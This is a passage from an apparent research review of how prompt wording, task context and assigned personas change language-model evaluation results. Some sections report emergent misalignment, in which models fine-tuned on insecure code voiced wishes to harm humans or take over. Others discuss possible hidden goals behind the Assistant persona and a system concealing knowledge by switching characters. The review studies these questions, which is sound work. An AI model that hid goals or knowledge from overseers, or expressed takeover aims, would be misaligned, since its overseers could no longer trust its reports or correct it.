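These results only partly weaken the case for using models as judges. Hua and colleagues kept the judge's instructions fixed while they varied the test prompts. Different instructions might have changed the accuracies they measured, but would probably not have brought back swings of 65 points between templates. Their judge only decided whether an answer matched a reference, a narrower task than rating accuracy and completeness from 1 to 5, as the SQuAD v2 judge did. Human graders largely agreed with Hua and colleagues' judge, and using GPT-4o-mini as the judge on ARC-Challenge gave almost the same results. But the researchers did not test other wordings of the judge's prompt, so the reliability of their closer rankings remains uncertain.

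Stronger judge models are not always less sensitive to wording. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested models that score a robot's attempts at a task. Letting the model reason before scoring made GPT-5.1 less sensitive to rewording but made Claude Sonnet 4.6 more sensitive. Subasic and colleagues recommend prompting the judge with several wordings and using the verdict that more than half of them produce. On one dataset, this raised the correlation with human scores to 0.63, from 0.54 for a simple average. The comparison may overstate the method's benefit, since cases without a majority verdict are probably the hardest to judge.

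### Wording effects that remain after better grading

Grading errors are less likely when a question has only two possible answers. Thomas and Thomas asked nine models whether mathematical theorems were true or false. They reworded the theorems in up to eight ways, for instance by replacing "prime" with "has exactly two positive divisors". To keep difficulty from affecting the comparison, they looked at 43 theorems that every model judged correctly in the original wording. DeepSeek V3 rejected 4.7% of these theorems in at least one rewording, and Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected 41.9%.

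Random sampling explains very little of this. In a further experiment, Thomas and Thomas gave Haiku each version eight times. Haiku failed at least one rewording for 37.5% of the theorems it knew, and for 35.4% it failed a rewording consistently, answering correctly at most a quarter of the time.

Faulty paraphrases can also make models seem more sensitive to wording than they are. In one group of 15 rewordings of a theorem, seven changed its meaning by turning a one-way claim into "if and only if", so a model was right to reject them. Thomas and Thomas found these errors by looking for rewordings that most models failed after passing the original. The same check found four bad paraphrases among 129 groups of questions in MathCheck, an existing benchmark, and removing them moved GPT-4o from second to fourth place out of four. However, the check also flags valid rewordings that most models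 fail, so using it without human review could hide real sensitivity.

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, used automatic checks to filter paraphrases of factual and mathematical questions, then tested 13 models. Average accuracy typically changed by no more than five points. But up to 23% of questions received a different grade from the one they had under the original wording, once the researchers took the most common result across the paraphrases. Changes in opposite directions mostly canceled out in the average. (On the factual questions, some of the changes were between a wrong answer and declining to answer.)

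Faulty paraphrases may also explain part of this result. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, every model from a tiny Qwen model to GPT-4.1 lost between 3.3 and 6.4 points on average. A few faulty paraphrases would lower every model's score by a similar amount, and human checkers agreed with only 92–98% of the paraphrase pairings. Models that had memorized the original wordings could also show such a uniform loss.

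Tools can add sensitivity of their own, because wording affects whether a model uses them. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split a model's accuracy under a given wording into two parts:

accuracy = a₀ + c × (a₁ − a₀)

In this formula, c is the share of runs in which the model calls a tool, a₁ is its accuracy in those runs, and a₀ is its accuracy in the rest. Suppose a model is right 98% of the time with the tool and 50% without it. If a rewording cuts its tool use from every run to 60% of runs, its accuracy falls from 98% to about 79%, even though the tool works as well as before.

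Similarly, models that called the tool on the molecule questions were right at least 97% of the time, but some called it much less often under certain wordings. The accuracy gap between two models varied by a median of 17 points across wordings when they had to request the tool's output in plain text, and by 2 points when the prompt already contained that output. The three models tested with their built-in format for tool calls used the tool almost every time, and their extra sensitivity to wording disappeared. The built-in format helped less on tables and mathematics, where tools supplied only intermediate results. Qwen3-8B's rate of tool use on mathematics still ranged from 24% to 84%.

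### Training the sensitivity away

The simplest way to make a model less sensitive to wording is to train it on several phrasings of each instruction. Other methods penalize the model for giving different outputs to different phrasings, or push its internal representations of those phrasings closer together. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) compared these approaches on four models from two families. They improved accuracy but did not reliably make performance on a given example more consistent across phrasings.

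Sadrieh traces part of the difficulty to the training updates. Each phrasing produces a gradient, which indicates how to adjust each of the model's parameters. For 57% of the parameters, the gradients from at least two phrasings had opposite directions, and averaging them canceled about a fifth of the update's total size. Sadrieh instead finds the majority direction for each parameter and averages only the gradients that agree with it. This nearly halved the variation per example with little loss of accuracy, but only when training updated all of the model's parameters.

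The thesis also helps explain why averages hide so much variability. On average, 54% of the variability came from the interaction between the phrasing and the particular example, so a template that helped with one question often hurt on another. Choosing the single best template therefore can't remove most of the variability.

### How much is scoring error

For small models from 2024, scoring error caused most of the large swings in average multiple-choice accuracy. The evidence for 2023 models is weaker, because Hua and colleagues did not regrade them. The graders used on those models had the same faults, so scoring error probably inflated the early figures, but the models may also have been worse at following unfamiliar instructions. Some later models did have trouble with formatting. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only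 the character that separated worked examples in the prompt. GPT-4o's accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, ranged from 33% with a question mark to 79% with "@". Telling Qwen2.5-7B which separator the prompt used raised its score by 14 points, which suggests it had been misreading the prompt.

More recent models are less sensitive to some changes than to others. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) measured the largest accuracy loss from each type of change, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 lost less than two points when stray spaces, line breaks or quotation marks were added around the prompt, while open Llama and Qwen models lost 5 to 22 points. With paraphrasing, Opus lost 0.4 points and GPT-5, running with minimal reasoning, lost 5.7. With typos and other changes to individual words, they lost 6.5 and 9.3 points respectively,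 about as much as the open models. Stronger models have since succeeded both and may do better.

Rankings of similar models still change easily with the prompt. Romanou and colleagues compared six open models and found that a single change to the prompts altered their order in 63% of cases, including cases where only two adjacent models swapped places.

Nearly all of this work measures accuracy, which is a capability. The smaller amount of evidence on propensities suggests that rewording changes behavior fairly little on average. *PersistBench* (2026) tests whether models misuse what they remember about a user, for example by bringing it into unrelated conversations. Paraphrasing 50 test cases changed the rate of such leaks from 36% to 34% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet (one case) and from 68% to 76% for Gemini 3 Pro (four cases). *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) asked four models whether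 they would attend first to a living being or to an object, and found no statistically reliable shift across 262 paraphrased prompts. Neither result covers reworded harmful requests, which raise separate problems for safety tests.

For a current model with a sound grader, rewording a whole test usually moves the average score by a few points, but the result on any one question is much less reliable. Methods such as PromptEval, which estimates a model's scores over many prompt templates from a limited number of runs, can make the average more reliable, but they don't make the model's answer to a particular question more consistent.

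## How the surrounding task changes expressed preferences

A deployment context is the real task and setting in which people use a model. For example, someone asking which of two countries has the more interesting culture might want a quick answer, a school essay or a video script. Unlike rewording a request, changing the deployment context changes what the model has to produce. It also differs from assigning a persona, because the request doesn't tell the model to be someone else. The boundary is a little blurry, since a first-person video script makes the model write in the user's voice.

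### Fitting utilities to forced choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Utility Engineering* that language models have coherent values of their own. They showed 23 models pairs of short statements from a set of 500, such as one about receiving a kayak and one about global poverty falling by 10%, and asked which state of the world the model would prefer. The model could reply only "A" or "B".

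To turn the choices into numbers, they used a Thurstonian model, which works like this:

1. Ask about a pair several times in both orders, and record how often the model picks outcome x over outcome y. Some models always answer "A" when they have no clear preference, and swapping the order turns that habit into a 50–50 split.
2. Assume that the utility of each outcome varies randomly around an average, μ, with variance σ².
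3. Under that assumption, the probability of picking x over y is

   P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) ÷ √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

   where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.
4. Find the values of μ and σ² that best reproduce the recorded choices.
5. Check whether those values also predict choices that the fit left out.

For example, if x has an average utility of 1.5, y has 0.5, and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should pick x about 84% of the time.

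The fit would be poor if a model's choices were erratic or circular. Larger models' choices fitted better, and in the largest models fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a circle (preferring x to y, y to z, and z to x). The largest models also named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time in open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. So a model's answers to some pairs help predict its answers to others, at least when the questions are asked in a similar setting.

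The most widely quoted results are exchange rates. Mazeika and colleagues fitted the utility of N units of a good as a × ln(N) + b, with separate a and b for each good, then calculated how much of one good had the same utility as a given amount of another. By this method, one life in Japan had the same utility for GPT-4o as roughly ten in the United States. If someone asks it directly, the same model may deny valuing one country's people above another's.

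Mazeika and colleagues treat the forced choices as more revealing than the denial. But a forced choice and a direct question are both contexts, and the coherence of the forced choices doesn't show that they better predict what the model will do elsewhere. The method can also fit utilities to a character the model is playing. When the researchers told a model to answer as various politicians, the utilities fitted to its answers as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump correlated at 0.13.

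"Utility Engineering" tested whether the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini changed with the prompt. The tests translated the questions into six other languages, added typos, rephrased the questions, relabeled the options and put the questions after a long, unrelated software log. The utilities remained highly correlated across these versions. However, none of the changes made the choice part of a larger task. The software log came closest, but it gave the models no reason to answer differently.

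### The same choices in five writing tasks

Trhlik and colleagues tested that missing case. They opened their prompts with a line such as "You are writing a reddit post" and ended by asking the model to do the task and choose an option. The tasks were a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay and a vlog script, and a neutral version contained only the question. The model could write up to 768 tokens before committing to an answer. Five models, ranging from Llama-3.1-8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6, made over 1.2 million choices in total.

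In the first experiment, researchers asked the models to compare 15 countries on six questions. Four were mostly matters of taste, such as which country has cooler people, and two had a more factual basis, such as which has a higher life expectancy. For every model, question and pair of contexts, the researchers tested whether the choices differed. They found a significant difference in 37% of the 300 comparisons, when chance alone would produce about 5%. The share was 25% for Llama-3.1-8B and 55% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The test pools all 105 pairs of countries, so shifts in opposite directions can cancel out, and the test may have missed some real changes.

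The researchers also measured how paraphrasing and temperature affected Llama-3.3-70B. Changing the context made a significant difference in 37% of comparisons, paraphrasing in 10%, and changing the temperature in 5%. The temperature figure is no higher than chance would produce. The paraphrasing figure is rough because it comes from 30 comparisons and only one alternative wording of each prompt. But a separate test of individual countries' ranks gave similar results, with 8.9% changing significantly after paraphrasing and 35.6% after a change of context.

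A statistically significant difference between contexts can still be small. In one variant, Llama-3.3-70B had to answer without writing anything first, and its choices about life expectancy differed significantly between nine of the ten pairs of contexts. Yet in all five contexts it ranked every country from the Global North (a United Nations grouping of mostly rich countries) above every country from the Global South, so the order changed only within each group.

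Context had a larger effect on matters of taste. Llama-3.3-70B ranked Northern countries an average of 2.7 places above Southern ones in the neutral context, but only 0.7 places above them in vlog scripts. With the paraphrased prompts, the gaps were 2.4 and 1.0 places, so changing the context had a much larger effect than rewording the prompt in either context.

### A stable order with unstable exchange rates

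In the second experiment, Trhlik and colleagues repeated the utility test with 50 outcomes covering money, human lives in seven regions, animals, powers for AI systems, the model's own survival, and world events. They fitted a separate Thurstonian model for each context and set the utility of "no change" to zero.

The results partly support Mazeika and colleagues. Between contexts, a model's rankings of the 50 outcomes had an average correlation of 0.96, yet 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts. Both can be true because the correlation depends heavily on outcomes that are ranked far apart. A model that ranks a cure for Alzheimer's disease far above nuclear war in every context can still reorder outcomes that it ranks close together. The 60.8% also includes every outcome that changed significantly in any of the ten pairs of contexts. For any given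 pair, 21.9% of outcomes changed rank significantly, and the average move was 2.5 places out of 50.

Some of the outcomes that changed rank matter for safety. One was that an AI system "is prevented from autonomous replication and self-modification". When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked this above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a vlog script, and for none in the other three contexts. Someone who had tested only the neutral prompt would have concluded that Claude always ranked preventing the death higher.

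Exchange rates between outcomes changed more across contexts than rankings did. The researchers calculated the exchange rate for each pair of outcomes by dividing one utility by the other, then compared the largest rate across the five contexts with the smallest. For the median pair, the largest rate was on average 2.47 times the smallest across the models, ranging from 1.69 times for Llama-3.1-8B to 3.68 times for Claude.

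I would not put much weight on the exact figure. It compares the two most extreme of five contexts, and the typical difference between two contexts was 1.55-fold. Even if the same context were run five times, random variation in the choices would make the ratios differ somewhat, and the paper gives no such baseline. Dividing by a utility close to zero can also make a ratio very large, which may explain why a tenth of pairs varied more than 20-fold on average.

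The ratio also differs from the exchange rate that Mazeika and colleagues calculated. If saving a dolphin has a utility of 2 and saving a salmon has a utility of 1, the model wouldn't necessarily trade one dolphin for two salmon, since the second salmon may add less utility than the first. If utility grows logarithmically with quantity, a modest change in utility can mean a large change in the number of units traded. So we can't infer from the 2.47-fold variation how much GPT-4o's ten-to-one rate would change in a news article.

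Some of the variation seems to come from letting the model write before it chooses. When Qwen3-30B had to answer immediately, as in the original utility experiments, its median variation fell from 2.33-fold to 1.36-fold. On the country questions, however, requiring immediate answers raised the number of significant differences between contexts for Llama-3.3-70B from 22 to 41 of 60, partly because its answers became more consistent, which made small shifts easier to detect. Context therefore affects choices even without visible reasoning, but the size of the effect depends on the answer format.

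### The neutral prompt as one more context

In the country experiment, every model leaned more toward the Global North under the neutral prompt than it did on average over the five contexts, and more toward the Global South in vlog scripts. The neutral prompt was therefore not a good estimate of a model's average behavior across tasks. An earlier audit of GPT-4o-mini used bare questions and concluded that ChatGPT systematically favors the Global North. On matters of taste, three of the five models that Trhlik and colleagues tested leaned toward the Global South instead, and a bare question would have made all five look more favorable to the North than they were on average.

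The neutral prompt was also a mild outlier in the utility experiment. Outcomes moved an average of 2.7 places between the neutral prompt and the other contexts, compared with 3.0 for Reddit and about 2.3 for news, school and vlog.

The neutral prompt wasn't an outlier everywhere. When models compared countries, their vocabulary under the neutral prompt was nearly the same as in news articles, and vlog scripts had the most distinctive vocabulary. The neutral text was fairly formal and contained more hedging words, such as "perhaps", than text in any other context. Models seem to answer a bare question with something like a short, cautious essay, which may be a good guide to how they write news but a poor guide to how they write for social media.

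### Changed preferences or a different audience

A speechwriter for two politicians can praise different policies without changing their own mind. Similarly, a model writing for Reddit may be predicting what a Reddit user would say, or what the person asking for the post wants. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments can't distinguish a change in the model's preferences from a change in its guess about what the user expects.

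The design makes the second explanation quite plausible. The model had to choose a winner as part of writing a post or an essay, so its choice was partly a decision about what belongs in that kind of text. Qwen's immediate answers varied less, which fits this explanation because the model had no chance to write the post first. But the context line was still there, so an implied audience could have affected those answers too.

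Researchers could try to separate the two explanations by keeping the task fixed and changing the stated audience, or by having the model write the post and then make a real decision that nobody will read about. If the post and the decision favored different options, the post would be weak evidence about the model's own preferences. If the post and the decision both changed with the context, the audience explanation would look less convincing.

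Trhlik and colleagues argue that the cause doesn't affect their main claim, and for some purposes they are right. A newspaper checking whether its drafts will favor rich countries needs to know how the model writes news, whatever the reason. The cause matters much more for predicting how an agent would allocate medical aid. If the Reddit results reflect only what the model predicts Reddit posts will contain, they are little evidence that an agent's preferences are unstable when it isn't writing a post.

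### Scores that move while rankings hold

Even if every model's answers change with the task, some models might consistently lean further in one direction than others. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova et al., 2026) tested this with 224 short scenarios about cultural values. In each scenario, the 20 models had to choose between two legitimate courses of action. Half the scenarios contrasted religious or traditional authority with secular values, and the other half contrasted obedience with personal freedom and equality. The score is the share of choices that favor secular values or, in the second half, freedom and equality (emancipative values).

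Models chose the secular or emancipative option 80% of the time when judging someone else's behavior, but 57% of the time when acting as an agent. The scenario's topic mattered nearly as much as the model's role, with rates ranging from 55% for science to 76% for family life.

Rankings were steadier, mainly at the extremes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in every role on both scales. In the middle, T-Lite went from 19th to 4th on the obedience scale depending on the role, and gpt-oss-120b went from 4th to 18th on the religious one. Models also differed greatly in how much their scores moved. Mistral Medium 3.1's scores changed by less than 10 points between roles on either scale, while GigaChat 2 Max's changed by 46 on one and 39 on the other.

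These figures don't isolate the effect of the role, because each role came with its own scenarios. A model might look more secular as a judge only because the judge scenarios made the secular option more attractive. To account for this in the rankings, Didenko and colleagues shuffled scenarios between roles and estimated how closely the rankings would agree if roles had no effect. The average correlation between roles under that assumption was about 0.80 on the obedience scale and 0.56 on the religious scale. The actual correlations were lower, at 0.65 and 0.35, so the role did reorder the models to some extent.

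Didenko and colleagues conclude that rankings persist when the context changes, while Trhlik and colleagues conclude that preferences depend on context. Much of the apparent conflict arises because the two studies ranked different things. The first two rows below come from Trhlik and colleagues and the last two from Didenko and colleagues.

| What the researchers ranked | Contexts | Average rank correlation between contexts |
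|---|---|---|
| 50 outcomes, within each model | Five writing tasks | 0.96 |
| Nine models, by emotion or personality in their writing | Five writing tasks | 0.58 |
| 20 models, obedience scale | Four roles | 0.65 |
| 20 models, religious scale | Four roles | 0.35 |

The utility experiment tests whether one model orders outcomes the same way in every context, while the other three rows show whether several models keep the same order relative to each other. Suppose one model picks the secular option 40% of the time as an agent and 60% as a judge, while another picks it 70% and 90% of the time. Both models' scores depend on the role, but the second model is more secular in both roles. In both studies, a single model's scores change with context.

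They do differ over how to describe the model rankings. The second row comes from a side experiment in which nine models wrote about 100 topics and software scored the emotions and personality traits in the text. Its correlation of 0.58 lies between the two from GYROval, but Trhlik and colleagues took their results as a sign of instability because they fell short of perfect agreement, while Didenko and colleagues took theirs as a sign of stability because they beat chance. I think both descriptions are fair, but beating chance is a low standard for anyone choosing between two models near the middle of the ranking.

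As with rewording, models with similar scores swap places easily. In the writing experiment, a typical trait score differed from a reference text's score by only 0.3 percentage points. In GYROval, the models' average scores ranged from 55% to 84%, so the scores of the highest- and lowest-scoring models could shift without changing their rank.

### Giving the grader the context

Rankings can also depend on whether the grader knows the context. In Ai2's *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya and colleagues took open-ended queries, like the earlier request for help with pumpkin pie, and generated plausible details about who was asking and why. They then gave these details to the people and models comparing two responses.

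This extra information sometimes reversed which of two models graders preferred. It also made graders rely less on surface features such as style. Without the information, graders have to imagine the user, and those who imagine different people can reasonably prefer different answers. The researchers also found signs that models' default responses suit users in rich Western countries better than users elsewhere. As with the Northern lean of the neutral prompt, leaving out context seems to favor a particular kind of user.

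## Personas, simulators and what is being tested

Suppose a tester asks a model to play a pirate, and the model writes that stealing is fine. The answer might be evidence about the network, which could have played a very different character just as easily. It might be evidence about the pirate persona, a character with recognizable traits that the model enacts in its text. Or it might describe only how this network plays this pirate in this conversation. Ordinary chats raise the same problem, because the polite Assistant that answers users may be a character too. Testers need to know which of these a result describes before they can tell where else to expect it.

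### Simulators and their characters

*Simulators*, a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, is mainly about the distinction between a model and its characters. It defines a simulator as a model trained to predict data, which people can run forward by repeatedly sampling from its predictions. Simulacra are the people, AI systems and other things that appear in the resulting text. The essay compares the simulator to the laws of physics, which govern people and rocks alike without sharing anyone's goals. It argues that a predictive model can simulate agents with any goals, limited only by the model's ability. If so, a scheming or kind character in a model's output doesn't show that the network shares that character's aims or disposition.

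Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, compare a chatbot to an improvising actor. It keeps open a range of characters that fit the text so far, rather than playing one part studied in advance, and the range narrows as the conversation goes on. In their example, a user plays twenty questions with a chatbot, asking it to think of an object. When the user gives up, the chatbot names something that fits its earlier answers. If the user regenerates that last response, the chatbot may name a different object that fits equally well, because it never settled on one. They conclude that a base model (one without post-training) has no authentic voice underneath its roles.

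The role-play view also suggests a way to interpret false statements, which requires testing the model in more than one context. A model that is making things up will give many different answers when a tester regenerates its response. A model playing an honest character with outdated information will give roughly the same wrong answer every time. A deceptive character may be just as consistent within one conversation, but its lies should change with what the listener knows. In Shanahan and colleagues' example, a dishonest car dealer lies about a car's age to a buyer who knows only the mileage, and about the mileage to a buyer who knows only the age. A tester who played only one of the buyers could mistake the deception for an honest error.

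In an early experiment, researchers tested whether harmless text could change which character OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models answered as. They placed a poem, story, satire or opinion piece before questions about the model's views, such as whether acts are right because they follow moral rules, regardless of the consequences. After the stories, the GPT-3.5 model text-davinci-003 agreed with this position more often, while an older model agreed less often. The other kinds of text moved text-davinci-003's answers the same way, so the effect wasn't specific to stories. On many topics, answers to individual questions changed but the average hardly did. Answers about conscientiousness varied less in the more heavily fine-tuned models, possibly because post-training had fixed that trait more firmly.

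Those models are long obsolete. Shanahan and colleagues were also writing about base models, whereas nearly all evaluations now test post-trained models. They said it was unclear how well their account would apply after fine-tuning, when the distinction between simulator and character might start to break down.

### Spock reviews a film that doesn't exist

If a model simulates characters faithfully, a truthful character should admit when it doesn't know something. *You're not a simulation, 'cause you're hallucinating* describes asking ChatGPT to write reviews of invented films in the voices of famously truthful characters. The characters reviewed the films instead of admitting that they had never heard of them. The essay argues that plain next-token prediction explains this better than simulation does. People who haven't seen a film rarely post about it, so in the training data a question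 about a film is nearly always followed by an opinion.

Several commenters defended the simulator view. Some argued that asking for Spock's review implies that the film exists, so the model was correctly simulating Spock in a world where he had seen it. Another suggested that ChatGPT simulates a skewed sample of people, those who have an answer.

Both replies are reasonable, but they make the view harder to test. If every output fits some character in some imaginary world, then knowing the character no longer rules out any output. One defender more or less accepted this, and suggested using simulators, agents and token predictors as sources of ideas but dropping the labels for detailed analysis.

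Testers can avoid part of the dispute by checking predictions. One clear prediction was that Spock, being truthful, would admit ignorance, but he reviewed invented films instead. Whichever theory is right, a test of his honesty about real films would have been a poor guide to his reviews of invented ones.

### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, apply these ideas to post-trained models. Their account runs roughly as follows:

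1. During pre-training, the model learns to predict text by and about real people, fictional characters and AI systems, and so learns to simulate them.
2. Developers format chats as a dialogue between a user and an Assistant, and the model writes the Assistant's lines.
3. Post-training refines the model's picture of the Assistant. Each response that training reinforces is evidence about what sort of character would respond that way.
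4. Users then interact mainly with this character, so its traits largely predict what the AI system will do.

If this is right, traits that go together in people should also go together in the Assistant, so testers could use its behavior in one setting as evidence about its behavior in quite different ones.

The best evidence comes from emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior leads to other kinds. Marks and colleagues cite experiments in which models trained to write insecure code in response to ordinary programming requests began to express a desire to harm humans or take over the world. The two behaviors have little in common except that a malicious character is more likely to show both.

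A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose the odds are 99 to 1 that the Assistant is careful rather than malicious. A careful programmer inserts an unrequested security hole 1% of the time, and a malicious one does so 50% of the time. After one example with an unrequested hole, the odds fall to 0.99 to 0.5, or about 2 to 1. But if the user had asked for insecure code, both programmers would have written it, and the odds would stay at 99 to 1.

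Experiments also match the second half of this prediction. When researchers changed the training prompts to request the insecure code explicitly, the broad misalignment did not appear. Anthropic's *Persona selection model* reports the same for a model trained to cheat, and compares the effect of changing the prompts to the difference between a child learning to bully and a child learning to play a bully in a school play. The model's parameters don't literally store odds like these, and Marks and colleagues think it is somewhat too strong to say that fine-tuning only reweights existing predictions.

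The behavioral evidence is more anecdotal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 explained sugar cravings by referring to "our ancestors", and a Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it was wearing a navy blue blazer. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, the model gave the goal as making paperclips, the standard goal of dangerous AI systems in thought experiments. Post-training is unlikely to have rewarded that goal, so the model probably took it from stories about AI. This shows where the model gets a secret goal when the context requires one, but it's poor evidence that the model has one otherwise.

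Researchers also found a feature inside GPT-4o that became more active after training caused emergent misalignment. The same feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Misaligned behavior increased when researchers strengthened the feature and decreased when they suppressed it. So the training seems to have drawn out a character type the model had already learned. Marks and colleagues caution that features inherited from pre-training may simply be easier to interpret, which would make this kind of evidence look stronger than it is.

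Some model behavior doesn't seem to fit any character. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed in its private reasoning, answered that the equation was incorrect, and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues attribute this to the model trying and failing to portray the Assistant, as a novelist who doesn't know the boiling point of water will write a chemist who gets it wrong. The same failure could also explain the invented film reviews. This account is plausible, but a tester who uses the model's idea of the Assistant to predict behavior also has to know where the model fails to portray the Assistant accurately.

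### Whether anything besides the Assistant acts

Marks and colleagues are unsure whether understanding the Assistant would be enough to predict everything the system does. They describe a range of views about where goal-directed behavior comes from:

- **Operating system:** The network runs the simulation and has no goals. All goal-directed behavior comes from the characters.
- **Router:** Post-training adds a simple mechanism for choosing which character to enact. It might choose whichever one keeps users engaged, even if no character has that aim.
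- **Shoggoth:** The network is an alien agent with its own goals, named after a monster in horror fiction. It plays the Assistant only while this is useful.

Other possibilities lie between these, such as a second human-like character who is only pretending to be the Assistant.

The behavior of post-trained models outside chats is some evidence against the shoggoth view. When Claude Opus 4.6 received "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as part of a computer file. A base model would do much the same. We might expect an agent with its own goals to pursue them there too, although one that was good at hiding might not.

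Other results show that the Assistant's traits also appear in text outside its own turns. In the coin-flip experiment described earlier, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed a user's message with the result that led to a harmless task, but it may simply have favored the word "heads". Marks and colleagues ran 50 versions, including ones that swapped the tasks. The model still gave a higher probability to whichever result led to the task it preferred, while its base model was typically close to 50–50. *Clement Dumas's Shortform* suggests that the Assistant has some power over the simulator that produces it. But a shoggoth with similar preferences, or post-training that made all of the model's characters a bit more like the Assistant, would produce the same pattern.

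### What each view predicts about a test

The views can be compared by splitting the conditional rate r(c) by character. Let w_k(c) be the probability that the model enacts character k in context c, and r_k(c) the rate of the behavior when it does. Then

r(c) = Σ w_k(c) × r_k(c), summed over characters

If the Assistant is stable, its weight is close to 1 across a wide range of contexts. A test result should then carry over to other contexts where the Assistant's weight stays close to 1, as long as it behaves similarly there.

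If context determines which character a model plays, a test result carries over only to contexts that produce the same character. If another character gives harmful advice more often than the Assistant and appears more in real conversations than in tests, the rate of harmful advice will be higher in real use than in testing, just as it is when risky requests are more common. Testing the Assistant more thoroughly wouldn't reveal the difference, but measuring how often the other character appears would.

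If something outside the characters acts, testers can study every character correctly and still miss it. Marks and colleagues give an example with two characters, Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. A developer trains the model to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn a version of Alice who lies, or it could learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, neither character says anything dishonest, so both would pass an honesty test even though the system conceals what it knows. *Are we aligning the model or just its mask* points out that training has a similar gap, since methods that improve the persona might be most of what developers need under the operating-system view but would not be enough under the shoggoth view.

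### How much a persona changes

In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate what a persona contributes from what the model contributes. They took 40 short stories and drama scripts, stopped each partway through, and had six models play the characters from there. At each of 3,846 decisions, they ran the model again without the character's personality and goals, keeping only the name, factual memories and story so far, and treated its action there as the default. A judging model rated every action on a five-step scale, from giving way to using force, threats, theft or deception, and decided which steps suited the character's description.

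The model's default choice already suited the character in about three out of four decisions. So although the models acted in character 80–86% of the time, most of those choices were ones they would have made without the persona. When the default didn't suit the character, five of the models acted in character 54–68% of the time, and Gemini 3.7 Flash did so 36% of the time.

The figure of three in four probably overstates the agreement. The persona had already shaped the story, and the model could still read that story after the researchers removed the description. A five-step scale also hides many differences, since two quite different threats count as the same action.

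Zhang and colleagues describe the model as more cautious than the persona when the two disagree. This is a tendency with many exceptions, since the model's default was milder than the persona called for in one decision in six and more forceful in one in ten. At either end of the scale, a miss can go in only one direction. Characters were too mild in 20% of the cases where the persona called for crossing a line, a result the paper emphasizes, and too forceful in 33% of the cases where it called for giving way.

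The endings are better evidence of caution. Only seven of the 240 replays ended with a goal achieved, whereas the human writers resolved the central tension in 39 of the 40 stories. Characters mostly kept their goals and waited. But other language models ran the simulated worlds and may have contributed to the lack of progress.

Interviewing a character can be a poor way to predict how it will act. A character called Isolde Varne was supposed to place her own supremacy above any moral limit. She affirmed this in every interview and scored 100 out of 100 for her traits, but when a decision called for force, she backed down, just as the model did without her persona. Across all the characters, interview scores had almost no relationship with how often the persona changed what the model did (the correlations for the six models ranged from −0.22 to 0.09).

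### Drift in long conversations

A model can drift from the Assistant or from a persona someone has assigned to it. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews studies of drift from assigned personas, including one in which models departed from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation. One proposed explanation is that the opening instructions carry less weight as the conversation grows. In ANIMASK, however, the typical character's interview scores didn't decline over a median of 18 rounds, possibly because the software repeated the character's description in every prompt.

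How far a model drifts from the Assistant persona depends heavily on the subject of the conversation. *The Assistant Axis* measured this drift in three open models, using a direction in their internal activity that separates the Assistant from other characters. It found more drift in emotional and self-reflective conversations than in coding. The content of the user's latest message explained 53–77% of the variation in where the next response fell along that direction, so a model could move a long way without the drift building up gradually.

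The further the first turn of a conversation moved a model from the Assistant, the more likely the model was to answer a harmful question in the second turn, with moderate correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Harm also depended on which character the model played. "Angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. In two of the models, the researchers kept internal activity from moving too far from the Assistant's usual range. This cut harmful responses to prompts that assign a harmful persona by nearly 60%, with no loss on four capability benchmarks. The drift therefore seems to be part of the cause, although a good deal of harmful behavior remained.

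These models seemed to stay in character while coding, but Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *ContextEcho* that models can become less Assistant-like during coding sessions. They copied the context of a real session at various points and asked the model an unrelated question, such as its favorite programming language. In a fresh chat, a model might say that it has no preferences, while after hours of debugging it might choose Python. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless text of the same length. On a scale from 0 to 3, where 3 is fully Assistant-like, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower after the real session.

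In a larger analysis of 57 sessions, the change was already present a tenth of the way through and then declined slightly. Text from unrelated sessions had a similar effect. The change therefore seems to come from coding work in general rather than from the length or history of one session. The final question was the same in every condition, so the model's behavior can't depend only on the latest message.

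It's less clear how large the effect is, or whether it counts as leaving the Assistant persona. When Ding and colleagues had five models judge the answers, the judges disagreed even about the direction of the average change. Measures that needed no judge, such as how often the answers contained phrases like "as an AI", did show a shift. But answers to questions about the model's identity barely changed, so the Assistant may be talking more about its tastes rather than being replaced by another character. The shift varied widely among newer models. Claude Opus 5 shifted by 1.2 points, Claude Fable 5.1 by less, and GPT-6 hardly at all.

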